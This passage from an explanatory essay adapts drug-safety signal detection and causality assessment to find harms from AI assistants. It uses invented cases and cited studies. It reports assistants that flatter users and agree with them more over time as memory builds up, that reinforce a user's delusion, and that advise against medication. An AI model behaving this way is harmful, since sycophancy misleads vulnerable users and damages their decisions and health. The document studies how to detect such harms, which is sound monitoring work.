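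With drift, the reporting rate may also fall as the harm grows. Suppose 10,000 users have had an assistant with memory for one month and another 10,000 have had it for a year. The assistant harms 100 people in the first group, and 5 per cent of them report it while they can still remember how it used to behave. It harms 400 in the second group, but they have grown used to its behaviour and only 1 per cent report it. The analysts receive five reports from the new users and four from the long-standing ones, and could easily conclude that a year of stored memory is no more dangerous than a month.

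## Finding a signal in the reports

Raw report counts depend on how many people use a product and how readily they report, so drug regulators compare proportions instead. Disproportionality analysis tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. A product that gains users will probably receive more reports of every kind, but each harm's share should stay about the same.

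### The two-by-two table

Suppose a scheme has collected 10,000 reports about AI assistants, 1,000 of them about assistant A, and its coders have a standard term for excessive agreement, which Ruth's form lacked.

| | Excessive agreement | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other assistants | 40 | 8,960 | 9,000 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Excessive agreement makes up 2 per cent of the reports about A and 0.44 per cent of those about the other assistants. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is A's share divided by the others' share, which is 4.5 here.

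The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. The odds are 20 to 980 for A and 40 to 8,960 for the others, and dividing the first by the second gives about 4.57. The PRR and ROR are always close when the harm makes up a small part of the reports.

Analysts can also compare the number of reports with the number they would expect if the harm were unrelated to the product. Excessive agreement accounts for 0.6 per cent of all 10,000 reports, so they would expect about 6 among A's 1,000, but A has 20. The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected reports. An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. A's IC is 1.74. Analysts often add 0.5 to both numbers first, which gives the logarithm of 20.5/6.5, or about 1.66.

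Adding 0.5 is a simple form of shrinkage, which means pulling a ratio towards 1 to allow for chance. It changes the ratio for A only slightly, but has a large effect on product–harm pairs with very few reports. Among 100,000 pairs with an expected count of 0.1 each, about 9,500 will have at least one report by chance alone, and so a ratio of at least 10. With the added 0.5, a pair with one report has a ratio of only 2.5, while a pair with 100 reports against an expected 10 still has a ratio of 9.6.

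The FDA's measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), also starts from the ratio of observed to expected reports, which is 3.33 for A. The software uses the whole database to estimate how much these ratios vary between pairs, then uses that estimate to set how far to shrink each one. Ratios based on few reports shrink the most. This table alone isn't enough to calculate A's EBGM, which depends on all the other pairs in the database.

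The table below gives the usual thresholds from *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024). Its last column shows who used each measure in 2011, according to *Hypersensitivity reactions to anticancer agents*.

| Measure | Result for A | Usual threshold | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 4.5 | At least 2, with a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | MHRA |
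| ROR | 4.57 | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 1, and at least 3 reports | Netherlands Pharmacovigilance Centre |
| IC | 1.66 | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | World Health Organization |
| EBGM | Needs the whole database | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 | FDA |

A passes every test that can be run on this table. Its chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the table differs from what chance would produce, is about 34. The confidence interval for its ROR runs from 2.7 to 7.9, and the lower end of the interval for its IC is just over 0.9.

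Cutroneo and colleagues call such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It becomes a signal in the ordinary sense only after someone has read the reports behind it and checked that the problem is new. The PRR also doesn't measure risk. If A's maker fixed a billing fault that had caused 500 of the other complaints, excessive agreement would make up 20 of the remaining 500 reports, and the PRR would double to 9 even though the assistant had not become more agreeable.

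The choice of term also matters. Suppose the coders had only a general term for bad advice, and 10 per cent of each assistant's reports described factual mistakes. The scheme would then have 120 reports of bad advice among A's 1,000 and 940 among the other 9,000, and the PRR would fall from 4.5 to 1.15.

### How well these methods perform

In *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) tested the FDA's method on recently recognised reactions. They collected 62 pairs of a drug and a reaction that the FDA had added to drug labels in 2013, and 75 other pairings of the same drugs and reactions that the labels did not link. They calculated EBGM scores from the reports the FDA had received by different dates.

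With all the data up to autumn 2013, a randomly chosen true pair had an 81 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure was 77 per cent with data up to the end of 2011, about a year before the label changes, and 70 per cent with data up to the end of 2007. The reports therefore contained a fairly weak warning years before the label changes. The FDA can begin investigating up to two years before it changes a label, so the method's real lead over the agency may be shorter.

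The usual threshold, which requires the lower end of the interval to reach 2, would have missed at least half of the true pairs. Even with all the data, their median EBGM was 1.65, and the lower end of an interval cannot exceed the estimate.

Harpaz and colleagues also left out drug abuse, misuse, dependence and withdrawal, because these are hard to identify reliably in medical data. They are among the drug harms most like a gradual change in behaviour, so the test is little evidence of how well the method would work on Ruth's problem.

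*Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* (Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues, 2019) examined reactions in the Dutch database that typically began at least a week after the patient started the drug. The ROR flagged between 60 and 87 per cent of the reactions listed in the product information, depending on how many reports and how long a delay the researchers required. Between 93 and 100 per cent of the drug-reaction pairs it flagged were listed. However, the paper's figures imply that roughly nine in ten of all the pairs tested were listed, so choosing pairs at random would have done almost as well on this measure.

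The choice of measure seems to matter less than the choice of threshold. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* describes PROTECT, a European research project that concluded that regulators can choose whichever measure is easiest to use. The threshold should depend on how early they want to detect problems and how many false leads they have the capacity to check. PROTECT also found that calculating separate results for different age groups and countries worked better than combining them into one adjusted figure. An AI scheme could likewise calculate separate results according to how long people have used an assistant.

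These methods have proved useful for drugs. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* states that they can all find signals years earlier than traditional manual review. But Cutroneo and colleagues think they work best for rare events that drugs usually cause, such as one dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. They are less suited to common events with many causes, such as heart disease. Ruth's lease is one of these common events, since many people sign bad leases without any help from an assistant.

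### Publicity and lawsuits

News coverage can quickly raise the number of reports. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* followed reports in New Zealand after patients switched to a generic version of venlafaxine, an antidepressant. The national reporting centre received an average of 6 reports a month in the five months before any coverage, about 26 a month after newspaper coverage, and 79 a month during the four months when television covered the story. Some patients may have developed real symptoms because they expected them (a nocebo effect), and others may have reported symptoms they would otherwise have ignored. *Health Scares*, a review, describes a similar association between newspaper coverage and reports about the HPV vaccine.

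If a newspaper story about assistant A's flattery raised reports of excessive agreement from 20 to 60, A's PRR would rise from 4.5 to about 13. If a story about flattery by chatbots in general tripled these reports for every assistant, A's PRR would be about 4.4. Comparing proportions therefore protects against publicity that affects all products equally, but not against publicity about one of them.

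Lawsuits can distort the figures even more. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20.7 million FDA reports to find drugs that might cause bone tissue outside the jaw to die. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug and the subject of mass litigation in the US, had an ROR of 157.9. Lawyers had sent 84.5 per cent of the reports of this harm. When Qi and colleagues kept only reports from health professionals, the ROR fell to 6.33, close to the 6.24 they found in Canada's database. The remaining association may be real, but most of the original ROR was due to who sent the reports.

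Families have already sued chatbot companies over suicides, so litigation could distort reporting to an AI scheme too. The scheme should at least record whether a lawyer sent each report. Restricting the analysis to reports from professionals would be harder, because few complaints about an assistant's advice come from anyone with professional knowledge of the case.

### How one product hides another

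A notorious product can also hide a problem with a different product, which is called masking. Suppose the 9,000 reports about other assistants include 1,000 about assistant B, and 200 of those describe excessive agreement. The remaining 8,000 include another 36 such reports. The rate for A is still 2 per cent, but the rate for all the others is now 2.6 per cent, so A's PRR falls to about 0.76. If the analysts leave out B's reports, A's PRR returns to 4.4.

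Qi and colleagues found strong masking in their data. They chose 34 drugs with no plausible connection to bone death, such as antihistamines and statins. The RORs for these drugs should have been around 1, but the median was 0.16, because a few groups of drugs accounted for so many of the bone death reports. Removing the drugs most responsible for the masking raised the estimates for other drugs about 2.35-fold.

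Masking can be less serious than it looks. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compared several drugs with one another, and methylphenidate alone supplied 51.3 per cent of the reports. When the researchers repeated the analysis against reports on all children's medicines, methylphenidate still showed no strong signal, so masking probably didn't explain its good result. They also note that important masking is uncommon in large databases, but a database covering only five or six AI assistants would not have that advantage.

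### When every product has the same fault

Now suppose that A is the market leader and that all assistants have become equally sycophantic.

| | Excessive agreement | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 140 | 7,000 | 2% |
| All other assistants | 60 | 3,000 | 2% |

The PRR is exactly 1. It would still be 1 if the problem became twice as common everywhere, because both shares would rise together.

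Drug databases are less prone to this failure because they cover thousands of very different products. If all statins cause muscle pain, analysts can still compare statins with antibiotics and eye drops. The leading assistants are much more alike. Their makers train them in similar ways and sell similar memory features. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a short user profile increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models. If a scheme compared these assistants only with one another, the comparison group would have the same fault.

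Changing the comparison group can help, but choosing one takes judgement. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart, which might stand out against all other drugs but not against other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. They recommend starting with the whole database. For AI, that could mean adding reports about search engines or banking apps. But banking apps rarely tell users they are right, so even an acceptable assistant might then have a very high ratio.

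Market concentration causes another problem for the IC and EBGM, because their expected counts include the product under investigation. In the table above, A accounts for 70 per cent of all reports, so analysts would expect it to have 140 of the 200 reports of excessive agreement. Even if all 200 concerned A, the ratio of observed to expected reports would be only 1.43, so A could never reach the FDA's usual threshold of 2. The PRR and ROR have no such ceiling because they leave A out of the comparison group. This is a realistic problem, since *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80 per cent to around 60 per cent during 2024 and 2025.

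### Monitoring one product over time

Analysts can compare a product with its own past instead of with another product. A cumulative sum, a technique from factory quality control, adds up small increases that would be unremarkable on their own.

Suppose assistant A normally gets 10 reports of excessive agreement a month, and the analysts want to know if the figure rises to about 14. They choose the midpoint, 12, as a reference value. Each month they add the number of reports to a running total and subtract 12. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero, so that quiet months can't cancel out a later rise. They investigate if the total goes above 10.

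| Month | Reports | Reports minus 12 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | +3 | 6 |
| 5 | 17 | +5 | 11 |

The alarm comes in month five. A rule that looked only for a single extreme month would probably not have triggered, because if the normal figure is 10, chance alone typically moves it by about three in either direction. A lower alarm level would give earlier warnings but more false ones.

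This method could detect a fault that all assistants share if the fault gets worse over time. But it brings back the problem that proportions were meant to solve. If A gained 50 per cent more users and nothing else changed, it would receive about 15 reports a month and set off the alarm in the fourth month. The company could prevent this by raising the reference value in line with the number of users, but an outside scheme would need the company to share that number. Publicity and a new reporting button would also cause alarms, and neither can be corrected for as simply.

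### Counting from each user's first day

Even a perfectly adjusted cumulative sum can miss per-user drift. Suppose that every month 1,000 people start using an assistant with memory, and each stops after six months. As the memory builds up, the assistant becomes more agreeable. The chance of a report is 1 in 1,000 in a user's first month and rises by 1 in 1,000 each month, reaching 6 in 1,000 in the sixth.

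Once the product has been on sale for six months, it always has 1,000 users in each month of use. The scheme receives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 reports in each of June, July and August. The monthly count is flat although every user's assistant is getting worse, so a cumulative sum that treats 21 as normal will never raise an alarm.

To find the drift, analysts need to sort the reports by how long each person had been using the assistant. The pattern is then obvious, because six times as many reports come from people in their sixth month of use as from people in their first. Sorting by calendar date is still the right way to find a change that reaches all users at once, such as the GPT-4o update, so a scheme should sort its reports both ways.

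Monthly totals would have helped analysts find a signal during the product's first six months, when the count rose from 1 to 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21. The number of users was also growing, but the rate rose too, from 1 to 3.5 reports per 1,000 users. Analysts who missed this rise, or attributed it to growing awareness of the scheme, would not have found the signal in later monthly totals.

Sorting reports by time since starting also requires a separate exposure denominator for each month of use. The table compares the example above with one in which 32,000 people start on the same day and half of the remaining users leave each month.

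| Month of use | Reports per 1,000 users | Reports if 1,000 users are in each month of use | Reports if half leave each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Reports in the last column fall from 32 to 6, and an analyst who didn't know how many people had left might conclude that the assistant improves with use. The people who leave may also differ from those who stay. If users who dislike flattery leave early, the remaining users will be the least likely to complain, and even the rate per 1,000 users could fall as the drift continues.

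### Time to onset

Drug analysts already use a similar method called time-to-onset analysis. For each report, they count the days from the start of treatment to the start of the reaction, then examine how these intervals are distributed. For Ruth, the interval from her first conversation in January to the lease in early July would be about six months.

Qi and colleagues fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for the time until something happens, to their intervals. Its shape parameter shows how the risk changes among people who have not yet had the reaction. A value below 1 means the risk falls the longer they take the drug, about 1 means it stays constant, and above 1 means it rises. Per-user drift should produce a value above 1 if reporting is equally complete at every stage and the analysts allow for users who leave.

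Many reports lack the dates needed to calculate the interval between the start of treatment and the reaction. Qi and colleagues could calculate it for only 27.1 per cent of their cases. *Cross-national pharmacovigilance of drug-induced intestinal obstruction* started with 106,660 report-drug pairs and could use 43.6 per cent of them. Most of the others had no usable date, and in 5,762 the reaction had supposedly begun before the treatment or more than ten years after it. Among the usable pairs the median interval was 100 days, so reporting schemes do receive reports of slow reactions. An AI company could supply the start date automatically, though it would have to choose between the day someone opened the account and the day they switched on memory.

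The dates that reports do include may be biased. Scholl and colleagues point out that people are less likely to connect a problem with a drug they started long ago, so slow reactions are under-represented. A rising risk could then look constant or even falling, as it could when users grow accustomed to a drifting assistant.

Scholl and colleagues also tested whether time to onset could find signals by itself. They looked for drugs whose time to onset differed from that of other drugs with the same reported reaction. This method flagged only 8 to 34 per cent of known reactions, while the ROR flagged 60 to 87 per cent. Among drug-reaction pairs with at least five reports, it flagged 16 per cent when the typical delay was at least a week and 8 per cent when the delay was at least two months. It did worst on the slowest reactions, perhaps partly because they had fewer reports. The ROR also found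 96 per cent of the reactions that the best-performing version of the timing method found.

The test also shares the PRR's weakness in a market of similar products. If every assistant drifts at the same pace, the intervals will look alike, and no product will stand out. For AI, it would be more useful to examine how a single product's rate changes over time.

### Comparing users of the same product

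An analyst can also divide one product's reports by how people use it. The market leader's 140 reports of excessive agreement among 7,000 gave a PRR of 1 in the comparison with other assistants. Suppose 4,000 of its reports come from people with memory switched on, and 120 of these describe excessive agreement. The other 3,000 come from people with memory off, and 20 of these describe it. The shares are 3 per cent and 0.67 per cent, so the PRR is 4.5, which points to a problem that could not be seen in the comparison with other assistants.

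The company knows how many people use each setting, so it could calculate reports per 1,000 users, instead of shares of reports, for each month of use. If the rate rose from month to month with memory on but not with memory off, that would be much better evidence of drift than either comparison alone.

A higher rate of complaints from people with memory on would still not be conclusive, because people choose their settings. Someone who turns memory off may be more suspicious of technology, use the assistant less often or ask it different questions. Drug researchers face a similar problem, called channelling, when doctors give a newer drug to their sickest patients, which makes it appear more dangerous than it is. People with memory on might also ask more personal questions, where the assistant is more likely to agree with them, and so have more to complain about even if memory had no effect.

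Comparing model versions works best for changes shared across users. The self-harm study in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The estimates were about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October to December. These figures come from the company's tests, not incident reports, but a reporting scheme that recorded the model version could check whether complaints changed at the same points.

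A new version may attract extra reports just because it is new. Drug analysts call a similar peak in reports after a drug's approval the Weber effect, although Cutroneo and colleagues warn that it doesn't occur with every drug. Comparing each version's first month with the previous version's first month would be fairer than comparing it with that version's last month. This might still mislead if users' stored memories carried over, since people would start the new version with an assistant that had already drifted.

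### What AI incident counts can show

Researchers studying trends in AI harms mostly rely on databases of news coverage. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public but draws mainly on news reports, and the OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In 2026, several groups tried to work out what the counts in such databases mean.

The self-harm study concerned US users seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers found 8 matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and composite accounts, they had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

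The jump from 8 to 77 therefore shows mainly that the news media paid much more attention to the subject. The remaining cases show that such harms occur and set a minimum for how many there were, but they can't establish a trend. If each of four cases were equally likely to fall in either year, at least three would fall in 2025 about 31 per cent of the time.

A single entry in the AI Incident Database can outweigh all the others. The database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two composite entries, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

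The researchers then estimated the true numbers without using the incident counts. They took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to estimates of how many Americans use any chatbot each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and multiplied the result by the estimated share of undesired responses.

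| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | About 3 times |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm grew. In the framework, this pattern is "mitigating". The other categories are "escalating", where use and harm per use both grow, "concentrating", where use falls but harm per use grows, and "receding", where both fall. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers put the probability of "mitigating" at 59 per cent, of "escalating" at 10 per cent, and of the data being too uncertain to classify at 32 per cent.

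The apparent fall from 60 to 33 per cent depends entirely on OpenAI's test results. The researchers multiplied the number of conversations by OpenAI's failure rates and then divided by the same number, so both percentages are averages of those rates. The calculation assumes that every other chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT. It probably also overstates the number of failures, because it applies rates that OpenAI measured on especially challenging conversations to all conversations about self-harm.

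*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares news-based incident counts with better data from California, which requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and to disclose how many miles the cars drive. The correlation between the monthly figures from January 2019 to February 2025 was only 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which suggests that the news-based counts were a poor guide to the danger. Allowing for a delay in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

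The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", first using the news-based counts and then using the official reports. The two versions agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. This gives a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.062, where 1 is perfect agreement. Self-driving cars are a relatively easy case because a collision is a visible event on a known date, so news counts are unlikely to do better with gradual changes in an assistant's advice.

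Abraham and colleagues propose three corrections. They estimate how many recent incidents have yet to enter the database, divide the counts by a measure of use, and adjust for media attention with Google search data. The correction for attention needs care because a real fault can cause the attention. Searches about ChatGPT's flattery would have risen in April 2025 because of the GPT-4o update, and analysts who treated those searches as noise could remove part of the signal they were looking for. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the statistics are inadequate without experts who know how people use the technology.

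Other work gives further reasons for caution. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI systems that carry out tasks, includes more incidents from companies that disclose their problems well. It also records a malware campaign as one incident, however many victims there were. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public attention raises the counts, while growing familiarity with AI lowers them by making individual incidents less newsworthy. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

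Sidhu and colleagues add that finding patterns across incidents requires common categories and a common reporting system. Without them, analysts can't reliably fill in even the basic two-by-two table, because one database might record a case like Ruth's as bad financial advice and another as emotional manipulation.

Even with better data, the self-harm framework would miss some kinds of change. It compares one period with the next, and its developers acknowledge that it can't detect a rise and fall within a single period. The total for 2025 would therefore hide the effect of the GPT-4o update. The framework could also miss per-user drift. In the example with 21 reports a month, harm and use are the same every year, so it would find no change.

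## Judging whether the product caused a particular case

A high reporting ratio can justify an investigation, but someone still has to judge the individual cases behind it. Drug safety staff do this through causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely the product is to have caused a particular reported case. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that found 34 methods. Two of the most common are the WHO-UMC system, which the World Health Organization shares with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, and the Naranjo scale.

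### Categories and points

An assessor using the WHO-UMC system reads the whole case and places it in one of six categories. Four range from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely". "Conditional" is a temporary label for a case that needs more information, and "unassessable" is for a case that nobody can judge. The guidance is deliberately loose, so the choice of category depends a lot on the assessor's experience.

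*Adverse Reaction Reporting* (2013), from the New Zealand regulator Medsafe, distinguishes "certain" cases from "probable" ones. Both require that the timing fits, that other illnesses and drugs are poor explanations, and that the patient improved after stopping the medicine. A "certain" case also requires that the reaction came back when the patient restarted the medicine, if restarting was appropriate.

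*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) replaced the overall impression with ten questions. "Don't know" always scores 0. The last column shows the scores for Carol's hepatitis, assuming her doctors stopped the injections, her liver recovered, and tests ruled out viruses, alcohol and gallstones.

| Question | Yes | No | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
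| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event come after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping it? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the reaction return on restarting? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Could other causes explain the reaction on their own? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
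| Was it worse at higher doses or milder at lower ones? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to such a drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Carol scores 6, which is "probable". If the hospital had never tested for other causes, she would score 4, or only "possible", even though her liver and the drug would be the same.

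Ruth's case would score 2. It gets two points because she signed the lease after she started using the assistant and one because the lease is on paper, and it loses one because people sign bad leases for many other reasons. It would get the same two points for timing if she had signed in her first week, before any drift. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver damage from drugs, similarly criticises the scale for not counting how long the reaction took to appear.

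### Stopping and restarting

Dechallenge means stopping the product to see whether the harm fades, and rechallenge means restarting it to see whether the harm returns. Together they are the strongest evidence available in a single case, because they compare the patient with herself, and her age, genes and other illnesses are the same on and off the drug.

Dechallenge alone is much weaker evidence than dechallenge followed by rechallenge, because many illnesses get better anyway. A mild viral hepatitis might also have cleared up in the weeks after Carol's last injection. Coincidence becomes a poor explanation if the hepatitis returns soon after she restarts the drug.

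If Carol's doctors restarted the injections and the hepatitis came back, an assessor using the WHO-UMC system could call the case "certain". On the Naranjo scale, however, her case would gain two points and reach 8, which is still "probable".

Few doctors would restart a drug that might have damaged someone's liver. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues found a positive rechallenge, meaning that the reaction returned when the drug was restarted, in only 6,228 of the 1,484,350 reports that the FDA released for 2024, or 0.4 per cent.

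### How far assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues asked two doctors and four pharmacists to judge 63 published cases, first using only the definitions of the four categories. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 between pairs of assessors. Six weeks later they judged the same cases using the ten questions, and kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86. They disagreed most on the question about other causes.

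Later results have been less consistent. LiverTox describes a study in which two reviewers used the Naranjo scale on 225 suspected cases of liver damage, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.17). With a scale designed for the liver, kappa was 0.71. This suggests that a scale for AI harms would need its own questions, because those written for drugs could give unreliable answers.

A more structured method doesn't always improve agreement between assessors. Mouton and colleagues had four experienced assessors judge 48 hospital cases, some with the WHO-UMC system and others with the Liverpool tool, which turns the Naranjo questions into a flowchart. Agreement (kappa) was 0.61 with the looser WHO-UMC system and 0.27 with the flowchart. One assessor favoured "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely", whichever method they used. Training may matter more than the choice of method. The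 three experts in Ha and colleagues' study missed their target for agreement in a first trial, discussed their differences, and eventually reached a kappa of 0.76.

Naranjo and colleagues point out that assessors who agree "could also all be wrong", because no independent test shows which cases the drug caused.

### Language models as assessors

The FDA receives far too many reports for experts to assess each one carefully, so researchers are testing whether language models can help. Ha and colleagues gave four models 55 cases involving 337 drugs. The best combination of model and instructions agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.64. It did well on "certain" and "unlikely" cases but identified only 28 per cent of those the experts had called "possible". This is a serious weakness for assessing AI harms, because many of them would probably fall into that category.

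Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues reported in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (July 2026) that GPT-5.2 chose the same Naranjo category as experts in 45 per cent of cases. The model's total scores had a correlation of just 0.08 with the experts' scores. Much of the disagreement concerned missing dates. In 99 per cent of the 723 cases, the experts gave no points for timing because the reports did not say when treatment took place. The model often inferred that the timing fitted and awarded two points.

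Agreement rose to 72 per cent when the researchers adjusted the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. But they chose the temperatures using a measure that included agreement with the experts, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain on new cases that experts have not judged.

Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, divided the work among four AI agents and reached 79.4 per cent agreement on the final category. A person turned the agents' reasoning into scores, so the figure measures the combined performance of the software and that person. Agreement was again weakest on other possible causes.

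Their data also show that a typical drug report contains little information. In all 1,562 pairs of a drug and an event, both the experts and the assisted assessment scored 0 on the questions about restarting, placebo, toxic levels, dose and previous reactions. The other five questions are worth at most 7 points, so no case could have been rated "definite". An AI company could get several of the missing answers from its logs, including when someone started using the assistant and how much they used it.

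The system's rule of classing every psychiatric disorder as a subjective symptom would suit AI cases badly, because a report of delusions would normally earn no point for objective evidence.

### Scoring an AI case

Owen, another invented user, is 33 and had an episode of mania in his twenties. In February he starts spending half an hour a day asking an assistant with memory about a song he is writing. By May he spends five hours a day with it and believes that a record label is hiding messages to him in its releases. The assistant agrees with him more and more. In June his sister persuades him to stop using it, and over the next month the belief fades.

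The last column of the table covers a different explanation, in which Owen's mania was returning anyway and made him use the assistant more.

| Question | Score | Reason | Same score if illness drove his use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports | +1 | Doctors have published similar cases | Yes, because they concern other people |
| Event after use | +2 | He began in February and the belief appeared by May | Yes, if the relapse began after February |
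| Improvement on stopping | +1 | The belief faded within a month | Yes, if the episode was ending anyway |
| Return on restarting | 0 | He has not restarted | Yes |
| Other causes | −1 | Mania could explain the belief | Yes |
| Worse with heavier use | +1 | The belief grew as his hours rose | Yes, because the illness raised both |
| Objective evidence | +1 | The logs record the belief as it developed | Yes |
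| The other three questions | 0 | Not applicable or unknown | Yes |
| Total | 5 | "Probable" | 5 |

Owen's score is the same under both explanations, so an assessor cannot use it to choose between them. The problem is less common with drugs because a doctor usually sets the dose. Liver failure would not lead Carol to take more of her arthritis injection, but becoming manic might well lead Owen to talk to an assistant all night.

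The total also depends on two doubtful points. According to LiverTox, a case earns the point for earlier reports if at least two published accounts describe the reaction in detail, or if a reliable source such as a textbook or review article lists it. Assessors should withhold the point if they find the published reports inconclusive. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists 35 publications on psychiatric harm associated with chatbots, but some are reviews or opinion articles, and it describes causality as unclear. The point for objective evidence requires confirmation of the harm itself, and logs that show the assistant agreeing with Owen confirm only what the product did. His own messages are better evidence of harm, though no clinician observed him. Losing either point would lower his total to 4, or "possible".

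An assessor could also argue for a higher score. LiverTox's instructions distinguish an alternative cause from a factor that makes someone more susceptible. If Owen's history only made him more susceptible, and nobody has properly investigated whether he had relapsed, the answer about other causes becomes "don't know" and his total rises to 6.

Real cases are at least as hard to interpret. Abesadze and colleagues summarise one in which a 26-year-old woman came to believe that she could communicate with a dead relative through a chatbot. Her symptoms returned after she stopped her antipsychotic medication while continuing to use AI. This looks like a positive rechallenge, but stopping the medication could by itself explain the relapse. In another case, a 19-year-old man had been following a chatbot's advice not to take his medication. He improved after doctors gave him a long-acting injection,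 taught him about his illness, reduced his chatbot use and restored his contact with other people. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell how much reducing his chatbot use helped.

### Running the same question again

Carol's doctors cannot repeat March without the injection, but an investigator with the right records could do something similar with Ruth's assistant by asking it her July question about the lease again under different conditions. Suppose the investigator collects 100 replies in each condition and counts how many contain a real objection.

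| Model | Memory | Replies with an objection |
|---|---|---|
| July's | Ruth's in July | 15 |
| July's | None | 39 |
| July's | Ruth's in January | 40 |
| July's | Another user's, of similar length | 38 |
| January's | Ruth's in July | 16 |

In this invented example, Ruth's July memory is responsible for the change. Removing it or restoring the January version brings the objections back, while switching to the older model makes almost no difference. The other user's memory works like a placebo, showing that the effect depends on what the notes contain and not just on having notes. The investigator could then delete Ruth's notes one at a time to find which matter most.

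If January's model had objected 40 times with the July memory in place, the investigator would suspect that a model update had made the assistant more responsive to memory. That change would be shared across users, but its effect on each user would depend on what their assistant had stored.

Replay can also show whether the assistant changed or only Ruth's questions did. The investigator would put her January questions to the July assistant. If 40 per cent of the replies still contained an objection, only her questions had changed.

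Researchers already use replays, though not to investigate individual complaints. Jain and colleagues compared models' advice with and without real students' conversations and memory profiles. They found no significant change in GPT 5.1, which shows that a replay can provide evidence against a product being the cause as well as evidence for it.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared full conversations with the notes that memory systems extract from them. They wrote artificial conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, then asked the model a related question. They counted how often the model adopted the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly without any history. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, the rate was 5.7 per cent with the whole conversation and 18.1, 34.3 and 41.2 per cent with notes from three commercial memory systems.

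The notes were much shorter than the conversations, but they tended to keep the user's opinion and omit the assistant's correction. Bensal and colleagues also swapped the notes and the surrounding instructions separately. Both changes raised sycophancy on average, the notes more than the instructions. An investigator who had only Ruth's transcripts might therefore replay them, see little effect and wrongly conclude that memory was not the cause.

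### What an investigator needs

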